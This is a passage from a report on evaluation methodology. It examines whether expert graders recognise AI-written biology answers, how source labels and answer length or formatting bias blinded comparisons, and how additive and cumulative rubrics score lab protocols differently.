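For the German term papers, choosing correctly in 70% of pairs implies a d of about 0.72. If the same readers saw one paper at a time, they would be right about Φ(0.36) = 64% of the time. That is close to the physics markers' 62%, so the two groups may have been about equally good at the task even though their reported accuracies differ.

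The table compares the studies with expert judges on this common scale. Where a study gives separate rates for AI-written and human-written texts, the observed figure is their average.

| Study | Model | How judges saw the texts | Observed accuracy | Estimated accuracy one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | Pairs | 99.5% | 97% |
| Dennstädt and colleagues | OpenBioLLM-70B | Sets of four, each labeled | 75% | 75% |
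| Doru and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | Pairs | 70% | 64% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-4 | Individual submissions | 62% | 62% |
| Alnomasy and colleagues | GPT-4, refined by experts | Individual questions | 51% | 51% |
| Mehta and colleagues | GPT-4-based Bing Chat | Sets of six or seven, each labeled | 51% | 51% |

The conversion is rough, since it assumes that the judges' impressions follow a bell curve and that their cutoff is unbiased. It also treats the answers in a set as if the judges saw them separately, though they could compare them. But it shows that pairing accounts for only a modest part of the spread, since the Hannover evaluators would still have been right about 97% of the time without pairing.

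Graders who compare a pair of texts also know that one is AI-written, if the researchers have explained the design. Knowing that AI may be involved can greatly improve accuracy. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) describes a small experiment on conversations in which women were 85% accurate about whether they were talking to an AI when they knew beforehand that this was possible, compared with 52% when they didn't.

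Recognition rates are hard to interpret because someone asked to find the AI-written answer looks for signs of it, while someone asked to find errors in a protocol may never think about authorship. The medical-school assessors graded without knowing that any answers were AI-written and were then asked to guess, so a high score would have shown that they could recognize the source, but not that they had done so while grading. In most biology comparisons, graders know that they are evaluating an AI model, so they probably suspect AI authorship from the first answer.

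### Practice with AI text and knowledge of the subject

Knowing the subject seems to help little. In the German study, participants were right in 68% of decisions on more familiar topics and 72% on less familiar ones. The medical experts scored 72% and the humanities scholars 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physics markers had all worked on the course whose essays they were judging, but still got more than a third of the submissions wrong.

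Practice with AI-written text looks more useful, but trying a chatbot a few times is probably not enough. Nearly three quarters of the nurse educators had used ChatGPT, and they did no better than chance. In the German study, participants with at least a little ChatGPT experience were right 74% of the time and the others 67%, again too small a difference to mean much. The near-perfect group in the study by Russell and colleagues used language models frequently, particularly for writing.

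If familiarity with AI writing helps graders recognize it, older studies may understate how well today's biologists would do. Only a fifth of the participants in the German study, which ran in 2023, reported proper experience with ChatGPT. Chatbot editing is now so common in biomedical papers that a biologist recruited as a grader in 2026 has probably read a lot of AI-edited prose. But experts may also have started to write more like models, so it is hard to say how much this familiarity helps without asking graders how they use these tools and comparing their guesses.

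### Older models and small groups of graders

Model improvements alone don't explain the pattern, because newer models aren't always harder to recognize. The near-perfect Hannover result did use ChatGPT-3.5 from 2023, and three of the weaker results used GPT-4. But the German academics also judged ChatGPT-3.5 text and were wrong in 30% of decisions, while frequent users had almost no trouble recognizing text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro.

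How people use a model may matter as much as its age. Mehta and colleagues repeatedly prompted Bing Chat to improve its essays until they met the school's standards. Yeadon and colleagues gave GPT-4 a word limit and told it to discuss particular examples from the syllabus, such as Galileo's telescope observations. In Hannover, the researchers pasted in the hospital staff's questions unedited, including unexplained abbreviations, and gave no other instructions, so the chatbot had little chance of sounding like a colleague.

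All of these figures are imprecise because they come from few graders. Graders at the medical school guessed correctly 36 times out of 68, which is compatible with a true rate of about 41% to 64%. Those in the German study guessed correctly 48 times out of 69, which is compatible with about 58% to 79%. These ranges overlap, and they would be wider if they accounted for several guesses coming from the same person, so the two groups may not differ in ability.

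Small groups make the literature look more uniform than it is. Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, in which accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, and concluded that people are generally unreliable at spotting AI content. Several of the text studies tested experts. In one, twenty experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts only 54% of the time. Average accuracy across personal statements, essays and academic texts was 58%, weighted by the number of judges.

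However, the review's tally of studies that clearly beat chance depends heavily on how many judges each one had. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, however many texts they had read. Under the formula used, the lower limit for n judges with a perfect score is

n / (n + 1.96²).

With two judges, even a perfect score has a lower limit of 2 / 5.84 = 34%. Under this rule, the review's two admissions raters don't count as better than chance, although they identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. The three Hannover evaluators, who missed one answer out of 210, would not count either, because a perfect score from three judges has a lower limit of 44%.

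Ramos had some reason to do this, since two people can't represent a whole profession, and a hundred guesses by one person are not a hundred independent observations. But a wide margin of error means that we don't know how well other judges would do, not that they would do badly. The review also covers only one database, and Ramos screened the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records. It supports the claim that many people, including many experts, recognize AI text poorly, but it doesn't justify assuming that a particular panel of graders will.

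### What carries over to biology

None of the graders in these studies judged answers to laboratory questions, and every study outside Ramos's review used models released by the end of 2024. The medical-school essays are close to biology in subject, but students rather than experts wrote the human ones. The comparisons by Patwardhan and colleagues are closer in format to blinded biology comparisons, but the main text of their paper doesn't report how often graders recognized a model's work. The recognition rate for biology answers therefore has to be estimated from other fields.

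The effects of length and pairing should carry over best, because they have little to do with the subject. Biology answers are usually short, so they give graders less evidence than a term paper does. But the radiation oncologists had far less, with a median of 17 words from experts and 35.5 from the model, and still averaged 75% accuracy. By the same conversion as before, that would be about 83% in pairs. Graders who see unedited pairs like the two miniprep answers, where one is nearly three times as long as the other, will probably recognize the source at least that often. If the answers have equal lengths and plain layout, a rate near the 60–70% found for essays seems more likely, unless the graders use chatbots for writing every day.

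Biology graders also tend to read many answers from one model, so they have more chances to notice its repeated lists and stock advice. Most participants in the essay studies had little opportunity to do this. Each German academic saw two AI-written papers, and each medical-school assessor saw two AI-written answers.

The Hannover task was so easy because the chatbot's answer was almost always the worse one. That quality gap doesn't carry over to the UK AI Security Institute's biology tests, where the best models now outscore experts, so the better answer is more likely to be the model's. People may be slow to adjust. Hannover participants who picked the wrong paper often explained that they had underestimated the student or overestimated ChatGPT. In Ramos's review, university language instructors identified machine translations correctly only 28% of the time, well below chance, possibly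 because they took the better translation for a person's.

Some readers have instead learned to be suspicious of good writing. Doru and colleagues recount that a German court upheld a Munich university's rejection of an application essay that was "too well written" to be the applicant's own. A panel of biologists could easily include readers of both kinds.

On the institute's question set, a grader who assumes that correct answers come from the model would name the source correctly 61.5% of the time, as calculated earlier. A grader who still expects chatbots to make the mistakes would label every answer the opposite way and be right 38.5% of the time. A panel with equal numbers of each would average 50%, and an evaluator who looked only at that average would conclude that nobody could tell the answers apart.

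## What graders do with a source they have recognized

Recognizing an AI-written answer distorts a comparison only if the grader's belief about the source changes the score. Researchers test for this effect by showing people the same text under different labels.

### One answer under different labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 members of the public the same four medical questions and replies. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the replies and a physician had edited them. The researchers told one group that a physician had written the replies, a second that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together.

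Readers found the advice less reliable and less empathetic under the AI label, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The difference in reliability was 0.28 in the first experiment, which means a random reader from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random reader from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Readers were also less willing to follow the AI-labeled advice, but they found it just as easy to understand. Adding a physician to the AI label didn't help. Krichevsky and colleagues cite this study, under the name "Weis et al.", as a reason their own graders may have been biased.

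Labeling a text as AI-generated doesn't always lower readers' opinion of it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made headlines seem less accurate to 4,976 British and American participants, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. But Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labels didn't change how persuasive policy messages were, although most participants believed the labels. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people trusted advice more when they thought a nurse had given it, but their trust depended more on whether the advice matched their intuitions.

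There is less evidence on expert raters. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI model and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on par with experts.

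The radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher on a seven-point scale when they thought a radiologist had written it. They rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than correct advice, so the supposed author mattered about half as much as correctness. Among the other physicians, the supposed author made a difference of 0.22 points, which could be chance.

The label would probably change a rubric score less than that. The rating averaged four questions, and two of those were about the source more than its advice: whether the participant trusted it and would consult it again. The label also had no significant effect on how often participants reached the right diagnosis.

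A follow-up with 222 physicians, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), found no aversion to advice labeled as AI. All the advice was correct, and the label changed its quality rating by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results don't support the abstract's claim that physicians rated AI advice higher. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI.

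### Aversion and deference

Psychologists call the tendency to mark down or reject a machine's advice algorithm aversion. The tendency to give it extra weight is called algorithm appreciation, or deference. The general public mostly showed aversion when rating medical advice and headlines. Radiologists showed aversion in one experiment but not in the next, where their extra confidence looks more like deference. In 2021 Gaube and colleagues cited earlier work in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, though the preference was weaker among experts in the subject.

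Biology graders are experts in what they grade, so aversion seems more likely, but this is uncertain. The radiologists in both experiments had little or no experience with ChatGPT, which was released less than two months before the second paper. A biologist who has since seen models outscore colleagues may judge an AI-written protocol more leniently.

Experts can also defer to advice regardless of who gives it. In the 2021 experiment, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians made the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. A grader who accepts any confident answer will miss errors from both sources, which helps the source that makes more errors.

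None of these participants had to guess the source, whereas a blinded grader can only suspect it. An experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* comes closer to blinded grading. All participants read AI-written replies, some of them labeled as human. The more they suspected that AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathetic they found it. Suspicion may lower ratings as an AI label does, but less strongly, although readers could also have become suspicious because a reply seemed cold.

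Some graders recognize the source and still give both sources similar scores. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians rating messages for online therapy identified the source more often than chance, yet their quality ratings differed little between AI and human messages. They may have had no bias, or a bias could have hidden a real difference. *AI can help people feel heard* found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human ones, but that an AI label reduced this benefit. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the AI and human messages in that experiment scored equally when the labels were true. The experiment shows how a label's effect can cancel a difference between messages, but not how AI compares with experts, because the human writers had no training, according to a University of Southern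 California press release (USC, 2024).

### Swapping the labels on a pair

In a pairwise comparison, researchers can swap the labels, so that the AI-written text is presented as human and the human text as AI. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues did this in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) with crowd workers who compared rephrased paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive texts. Haverals and Martin did it in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of the retellings, then asked 556 people which text better matched each style. Separate groups saw the pairs with no labels, true labels or swapped labels.

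Two quantities describe the results. Let q be the AI's win rate if beliefs about the source had no effect, and let δ be the number of percentage points it loses when judges know the source. If a false label has an equal and opposite effect, the AI wins q − δ with true labels and q + δ with swapped ones. Then

q = (swapped + true) / 2 and δ = (swapped − true) / 2.

| Judges and task | AI wins, no labels | AI wins, true labels | AI wins, swapped labels | q | δ |
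|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 55% | 7 |
| People, rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 52% | 17 |
| People, summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 58% | 19 |
| People, persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 52% | 16 |
| AI models, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 47% | 17 |

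(The preference of "over 30%" that Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract is a relative change. In percentage points, a true label cost the AI text about 15 or 16.)

As the last row shows, the 13 models that Haverals and Martin tested reacted to labels more strongly than people did, so using a language model as the grader may not avoid the problem. The human label also named Queneau, so readers may have been responding to a famous author. The models showed a similar bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but no people took part in that test.

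Without labels, the AI's win rate stayed within three points of q in every row. That is what should happen when judges can't tell the sources apart, and the crowd workers mostly couldn't. If graders believe the correct source with probability p, and act on a guess as they would on a label, the AI wins

p(q − δ) + (1 − p)(q + δ) = q − δ(2p − 1).

The distortion therefore depends on the product of recognition and bias. It is zero if graders recognize AI text no better than chance (p = 0.5) or have no bias (δ = 0). At the 83% recognition rate estimated earlier for radiation oncologists judging pairs, a δ of 7 would lower the model's score by 4.6 points and a δ of 17 would lower it by 11. Both reductions are probably somewhat high, because a hesitant guess should change a score less than an explicit label does.

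### Observer bias in clinical trials

Medical researchers have measured a related problem directly. In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same outcome, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

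The researchers compared odds ratios, here the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. On average, odds ratios from assessors who knew the treatment were 0.64 times those from blinded assessors (uncertainty range 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find about 0.51, making a modest benefit look substantial.

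*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations for ratings on a scale, which are closer to rubric scores. Reis and colleagues found an effect of similar size with labels. The direction of the bias is also fairly well supported. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, which pools comparisons made within the same trials, concludes with moderate certainty that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits.

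Agreement between graders is poor evidence that they are unbiased. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. Disagreement was also more common in the treated groups (a median of 28%) than in the control groups (16%). Graders on a biology panel could likewise agree on most answers and still bias the result through a few borderline calls.

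The bias measured in medical trials may not be the same size in biology comparisons. If knowing the source multiplied a grader's odds of preferring the expert by 1 / 0.64, an even contest would become a 61% to 39% win for the expert. But trial assessors often hope that the new treatment works, and nobody knows whether a typical biologist favors the expert or the AI. The bias also varied enormously between medical trials, and it was probably reversed in one that compared two forms of the same antiviral drug.

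The unblinded trial assessors also knew the treatment for certain. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinded assessors had clearly discovered the treatment, which is the situation a biology evaluator worries about. But judging a free-text answer is very subjective, and exaggeration was greater in the trials with the most subjective outcomes, though that difference could be due to chance.

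### When graders recognize and reject nearly every AI answer

In Hannover, the graders recognized almost every chatbot answer and preferred almost every physician's answer. A simple model shows why such results can't separate bias from quality:

score = a + b × (an expert wrote it) + c × (the grader believes an expert wrote it).

Here b is the real quality gap and c is the bias. When belief matches the truth in 209 of 210 comparisons, the two bracketed terms are practically the same variable, so the data can identify only the sum b + c. Collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their graders were unblinded in practice and that confirmation bias may have affected the ratings.

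Other details suggest that most of the gap was real. All three graders gave the physicians' information a median of 5 out of 5 and the chatbot's a median of 2, and no label experiment described here produced a shift nearly that large. Errors such as calling tazobactam a sedative can be checked without relying on the graders. One grader recognized all 70 chatbot answers and still rated their language as highly as the physicians'.

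Bias may still have contributed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the graders' agreement was 0.94 on which answer was better but only 0.49 on which answers contained factual errors. They must have been responding to something besides the errors they noted, perhaps relevance, completeness, or the source. Graders can also recognize a model's answers without rating them poorly. In the radiation oncology study by Dennstädt and colleagues, reviewers identified most of the model's answers, yet those answers scored at least as well as the average expert's on 54% of the questions.

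A study arm with swapped labels would help separate the effect of an answer's quality from the effect of who graders think wrote it. The Hannover researchers could have labeled the physicians' answers as the chatbot's and vice versa. The physicians' answers would then still have won about 99% of the time if only quality mattered, but about 1% if only bias did. A result in between would mean that both contributed, although with rates so close to 0% or 100%, odds would be a better way to compare the effects than percentage-point differences.

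For the miniprep question, the evaluator would tell one group of graders which answer a molecular biologist wrote, falsely tell a second group that the biologist wrote the bulleted answer, and give a third group no labels. If the unlabeled win rate is close to the midpoint of the other two, suspicions about the source had little effect on the scores. If it is close to the true-label rate, graders probably worked out the source and let it affect their scores.

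The false label has to be believable, which is hard to achieve when an answer's style reveals its source. The Hannover graders probably wouldn't have believed that a clinical pharmacologist wrote a chatbot's answer. Evaluators therefore need to make the answers similar in style before swapping labels, and ask graders afterward whether they believed the labels. In their second experiment, Reis and colleagues asked participants to name the stated source and excluded the 9.4% who got it wrong, but the remaining participants could have remembered the label without believing it.

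Each grader should see only one labeling condition. Gaube and colleagues did this in 2021 because someone who sees both source labels may deliberately adjust their ratings. Swapping the labels deceives graders, so the study needs ethical review, and graders need an explanation afterward. Results from swapped labels should be left out of the main win rate.

A smaller bias takes more comparisons to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference between true and swapped labels, as in the literary experiment, an evaluator needs about 210 independent comparisons in each of those two arms. A 33-point difference, as with the rephrased paragraphs, needs about 36 per arm. If each comparison takes an hour, as in the professional tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues used, detecting the smaller difference would take more than 400 hours of expert time.

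### What bias does to a capability estimate

Aversion makes a model look weaker than it is, and deference makes it look stronger. Suppose a model's answers are exactly as good as the experts', and graders recognize the source in 83% of pairs. With a δ of 7, averse graders would give the model a win rate of about 45%, while equally deferential graders would give it about 55%. An evaluator who treats 50% as expert level would report that the model is worse than the experts in the first case and better in the second. If the evaluation is meant to test whether a model's advice could help someone do harm, underestimating the model is probably the worse mistake, because it can delay safeguards that the model already needs.

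Bias can also make a new model look better at biology than the last one when its writing has only become harder to recognize. If graders identified the source in 60% of pairs instead of 83%, the same aversion would lower the model's win rate by 1.4 points instead of 4.6, and the win rate would rise from about 45% to nearly 49%.

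## Why longer and tidier answers score higher

Graders' preference for longer or tidier answers can distort a win rate even when they can't tell which answers are AI-written, so making AI text harder to recognize does not fix this. The distortion usually favors the model, because its answers are usually longer.

### Early comparisons and their length gap

Longer answers were already scoring higher in ChatGPT's first month. In December 2022, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues gave the chatbot 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients (*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, 2023). Three health professionals compared each pair of unlabeled answers, and they preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 judgments. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians'.

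The physicians were volunteers on a forum, so their brevity is poor evidence of what they knew. Ayers and colleagues also compared the chatbot with only the longer physician replies, but this probably didn't make the lengths comparable. Only a quarter of the physicians' replies had at least 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's had at least 168.

One of their examples is especially hard to reconcile with treating a preference as a judgment of content. A patient had hit their head on a metal bar. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list with several paragraphs around it. The graders rated the physician's information higher, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.33, but all three preferred the chatbot's answer. The chatbot scored far higher on empathy, which may fully explain the preference.

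Later studies found similar preferences. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, ChatGPT's replies to complaints averaged 238 words, while the hospital staff's averaged 76. Between 87% and 97% of the 188 participants, most of them health care workers, preferred ChatGPT's replies. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated Ayers and colleagues' comparison, this time using online participants as raters. They also rated the chatbot higher, and its answers were more structured. None of these studies can show how much of the preference came from length, because the chatbot's answers were also longer.

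Extra length doesn't rescue a bad answer, at least when graders can tell that it is bad. The chatbot answers in the Hannover study by Krichevsky and colleagues were much longer than the physicians' and lost almost every comparison. Nor does length indicate accuracy. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, nurses' notes had a median of 25 words and were correct 98.5% of the time. Three chatbots had medians of 83 to 137 words and were correct 65% to 85% of the time, and the wordiest was the least accurate. (The nurses' correct answers served as the benchmark, which may have helped them.)

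### Experiments that change the length

To separate the effect of length from the effect of source, researchers need answers of different lengths from the same source. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write all the answers to 40 general-knowledge questions, in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. Some versions were correct, and others contained deliberate factual or language errors. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, and the major ones were false claims and bad advice. The judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 people the researchers call experts, who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects.

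Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated R₁ can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

against a player rated R₂, with a tie counting as half a win. The table applies this formula to their ratings and shows how each kind of long answer would do against a short answer with no errors.

| Long answer (about 100 words) | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
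|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| Spelling errors | 60% | 65% | 66% |
| One minor factual error | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| About three minor factual errors | 59% | 49% | 65% |
| About three major factual errors | 58% | 31% | 21% |

For the experts, 50 extra words made up for about three minor errors. Crowd workers tended to prefer the long answer even when it contained several major errors.

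Wu and Aji conclude that the experts were the least biased toward length, although halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 133 points with the experts and 121 with the crowd. The crowd's judgments were closer to random, which shrinks every gap between ratings, so it is fairer to compare the effect of length with the effect of errors within each group. Three major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 270 points with the experts, twice as much as halving its length did. With the crowd, they lowered it by only 66 points, about half as much as halving its length did.

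Longer answers still had an advantage when the experts rated accuracy alone. Long correct answers would have scored 69% against short correct ones, and even long answers with one minor error came out slightly ahead of short correct ones, at 57%. The smaller gaps could be noise, because the experts judged only 200 pairs in the main comparison, with as few as 28 for some kinds of answer. The longer answers also contained more information, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

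Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closer to doing that in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was correct. The answer stayed the same, but the explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or absent, leaving only a statement of confidence. Everyone knew that a model had written all of it, so beliefs about the source can't explain any difference in the estimates.

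Long explanations made participants more confident than short ones did. The researchers calculated that the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. But the added text didn't help participants spot wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Most were not experts in the subjects, so a biologist reading about a familiar method should do better.

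Participants also had much less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Unlike length, hedging could be a useful signal. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in a blinded comparison, hedging could hurt the more candid writer. Graders may trust the expert's "you probably overloaded it" less than a flat statement, even if "probably" is exactly right.

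### Bold type and lists

There is less evidence that people reward tidiness itself. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analyzed almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares two models' answers. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold type appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers.

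The paper calls this a format bias in people, but better models may also write longer answers with more lists. A proper test would remove the formatting and keep the words the same. The paper reports such a test with AI judges, but not with people. With 200 pairs for each format, GPT-4 Turbo favored the bold version in 89.5% of pairs and the list version in about 76%.

Zhang and colleagues do show convincingly how a mild preference for formatting can end up in the models. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers based on preferences learned from people or AI judges. One reward model chose lists 51% of the time at first, but 77.5% of the time after the researchers added examples favoring lists that made up only 0.7% of its training data. Chatbots trained using reward models with this bias then used more lists. The miniprep answer may be bulleted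 partly because earlier judges liked that layout.

### A comparison with length limits

In a Stanford study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the length gap before anyone judged the answers. They recruited 16 professors of contract law, who wrote answers to 40 student questions and then judged 2,918 unlabeled pairs. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that drew on the course textbook. On average, the models' answers beat the professors' answers 75.33% of the time.

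The professors had first written sample answers to their own questions, and half of those answers ran to between 50 and 108 words. Salinas and colleagues told the models to stay in that range, aim for about 90 words, and avoid bullet points and filler. They also lightly standardized the typography of all the answers. These controls were far better than comparing 211 words with 52. But the sample answers weren't the ones graded in the comparison, and the researchers don't give an average length for either side's final answers, so some difference in length may have remained.

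Length still predicted who won. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the judges' choices, using differences in length and six other features of the text. If everything else is equal and one answer is longer by x standard deviations, on a logarithmic scale, the estimated probability that it wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.634x)).

A difference of one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Structure had no detectable effect, perhaps because the answers had little of it once bullet points were banned. Answers with a higher reading-ease score did slightly worse.

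However, length alone probably doesn't explain the whole result. By that formula, the AI-written answers would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations longer on average to win 75% of the time, which seems unlikely given the word limits. The models also won more often than all seven features together predicted, and the gap between actual and predicted win rates was largest where the features favored the models least.

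The length coefficient may be too high because the regression has no term for who wrote the answer. If AI-written answers were both longer and better, the regression would attribute some of their quality to length. But seven features don't capture everything about style, so some of the unexplained advantage could come from fluent phrasing. Salinas and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as causes. The most persuasive sign that content mattered comes from a separate question, where judges could flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. They flagged 12.06% of professors' answers and 3.53% of the models'.

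The professors had about three minutes per answer and were asked not to look anything up. The result is good evidence that the models gave better quick answers than the professors, but weaker evidence about how their knowledge of contract law compares.

### How extra length earns credit

A longer answer has more chances to mention whatever the grader is looking for. Suppose each distinct point in an answer has probability p of matching something on the grader's mind, independently of the others. An answer with n points then contains at least one match with probability

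1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each point in an answer independently has a 20% chance of being one the grader is looking for, an answer with three points has a 49% chance of including at least one, and an answer with six has a 74% chance. The writer doesn't have to know which point matters. A grader who thinks that most failed minipreps result from badly placed elution buffer will be pleased to find that tip in the bulleted answer, even though the model listed it sixth.

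Graders may also read length as a sign of effort or knowledge. This seems the most likely explanation for what Steyvers and colleagues found, since their participants mostly couldn't check the explanations and had to judge them by whether they looked informed. Biologists are in the same position more often than you would expect from their job titles. For example, a plant geneticist on a grading panel may know minipreps well but have only a general idea of how to purify a protein.

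A tidy layout makes an answer quicker to search. A grader checking a rubric item about ethanol can spot the label "Wash buffer:" at a glance. If an expert makes the same point in the fourth sentence of a paragraph, the grader has to read that far to find it. A tired grader will sometimes miss it, so the layout can change the score even when the grader doesn't prefer it.

Long answers can also hide errors. Suppose a grader has time to check only four claims properly, and one claim in ten is wrong regardless of the answer's length. A five-claim answer contains 0.5 errors on average and a twelve-claim answer contains 1.2, but the grader finds an average of 0.4 in each. The longer answer looks no worse, and its seven extra claims can earn it more credit.

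Time pressure makes this plausible. In trial runs of the law study, a judgment took about 45 seconds, roughly enough to read two 90-word answers once. Direct evidence is mixed. With Wu and Aji's experts, one minor error took 25 points off a long answer and 65 off a short one, as this account predicts. But several major errors lowered the long answer's score more (270 points against 197). Length may hide minor errors but not major ones, or the numbers may be too noisy to tell.

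### Additive and cumulative rubrics

Graders seem to favor longer answers less when they judge specific qualities instead of overall preference. Zhang and colleagues looked at two collections of GPT-4's judgments. The winning answers were 36% longer than the losing ones when GPT-4 simply picked the better answer, but 13% longer when it scored qualities such as truthfulness and averaged the scores. The two collections used different questions and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

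A rubric can reintroduce the preference for length if it is additive, meaning that each item an answer includes adds points, whatever else is missing. The life-science tasks by Liu and colleagues work this way, as does the ten-point miniprep rubric used earlier. A cumulative rubric instead has ordered levels, and the grader stops at the first level whose requirements the answer doesn't meet.

The UK AI Security Institute's long-form task method uses both a cumulative score and a points tally to grade a model's step-by-step instructions for a laboratory project, which are often more than 3,000 tokens (word fragments) long. For the cumulative score, the requirements form a ladder from 0 to 10. Pencharz and colleagues have an automated grader score the instructions on this ladder ten times and take the median, which is meant to track how likely the instructions are to work. For the points tally,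 the grader goes through the same requirements as a flat list and awards one to four points for each, depending on its importance and difficulty.

In one example, only the tally distinguishes two answers. Both score 2 out of 10 on the ladder because they lack the same critical component. With that component, one would have scored 3 and the other 8.

The two scores can also rank answers in opposite orders. For example, consider an invented rubric for miniprep instructions with ten requirements. The first five are essential, in this order: break the cells open (2 points), neutralize the mixture so that unwanted DNA and protein clump and spin out (3), bind the plasmid to the column (2), wash it with a buffer containing ethanol (3) and elute it (2). The other five improve the result. Drying the column before elution earns 2 points, while the culture's age, a pause before the last spin, a concentration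 check and an adjustment for low-copy plasmids earn 1 each.

| Answer | Points (of 18) | Share of points | Ladder score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five essentials only | 12 | 67% | 5 |
| Five essentials and five extras | 18 | 100% | 10 |
| Essentials without neutralization | 9 | 50% | 1 |
| Essentials without neutralization, and five extras | 15 | 83% | 1 |

The answer in the last row is long and well informed but useless, because a miniprep without neutralization fails. It still scores higher on points than the short working protocol in the first row, 83% to 67%, but on the ladder it scores 1 and the short protocol scores 5. The extras are worth six points whether or not the protocol works, but they count on the ladder only once the essentials are in place.

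Cumulative scoring has its own weakness, since one debatable requirement can give a good answer a low score. Many of the petunia protocols that experts downgraded used a generic vector where the rubric required a named one. On a points list, they would have lost at most four points for this. Pencharz and colleagues themselves wonder whether naming the vector makes success much more likely. The order of the levels also matters. If neutralization had come fifth in the invented rubric, the useless answer would have scored 4 instead of 1.

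Troubleshooting questions are harder to arrange as a ladder, since the possible causes of a low yield have no natural order. An additive rubric can discourage indiscriminate listing if it deducts points for wrong or irrelevant suggestions. Suppose a correct item earns a points, a wrong one costs b, and the writer thinks an item is right with probability q. Including it gains

qa − (1 − q)b

points on average, which is positive when q is greater than b / (a + b). Without a penalty, any item with some chance of being right is worth listing. If a wrong item costs as much as a right one earns, the writer should list only what is more likely right than wrong. A rubric could also give points for naming the likeliest cause first, which would finally reward the expert's bet on an overloaded prep.

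### Extra content and padding

Longer answers score higher partly because they are more useful. A colleague who suggests five plausible causes helps more than one who suggests two, and a protocol that leaves out the drying step is worse than one that includes it. GPT-5's additional words about research papers included supported points that three experts had all missed. An evaluator who cut every answer to 70 words would lose such points.

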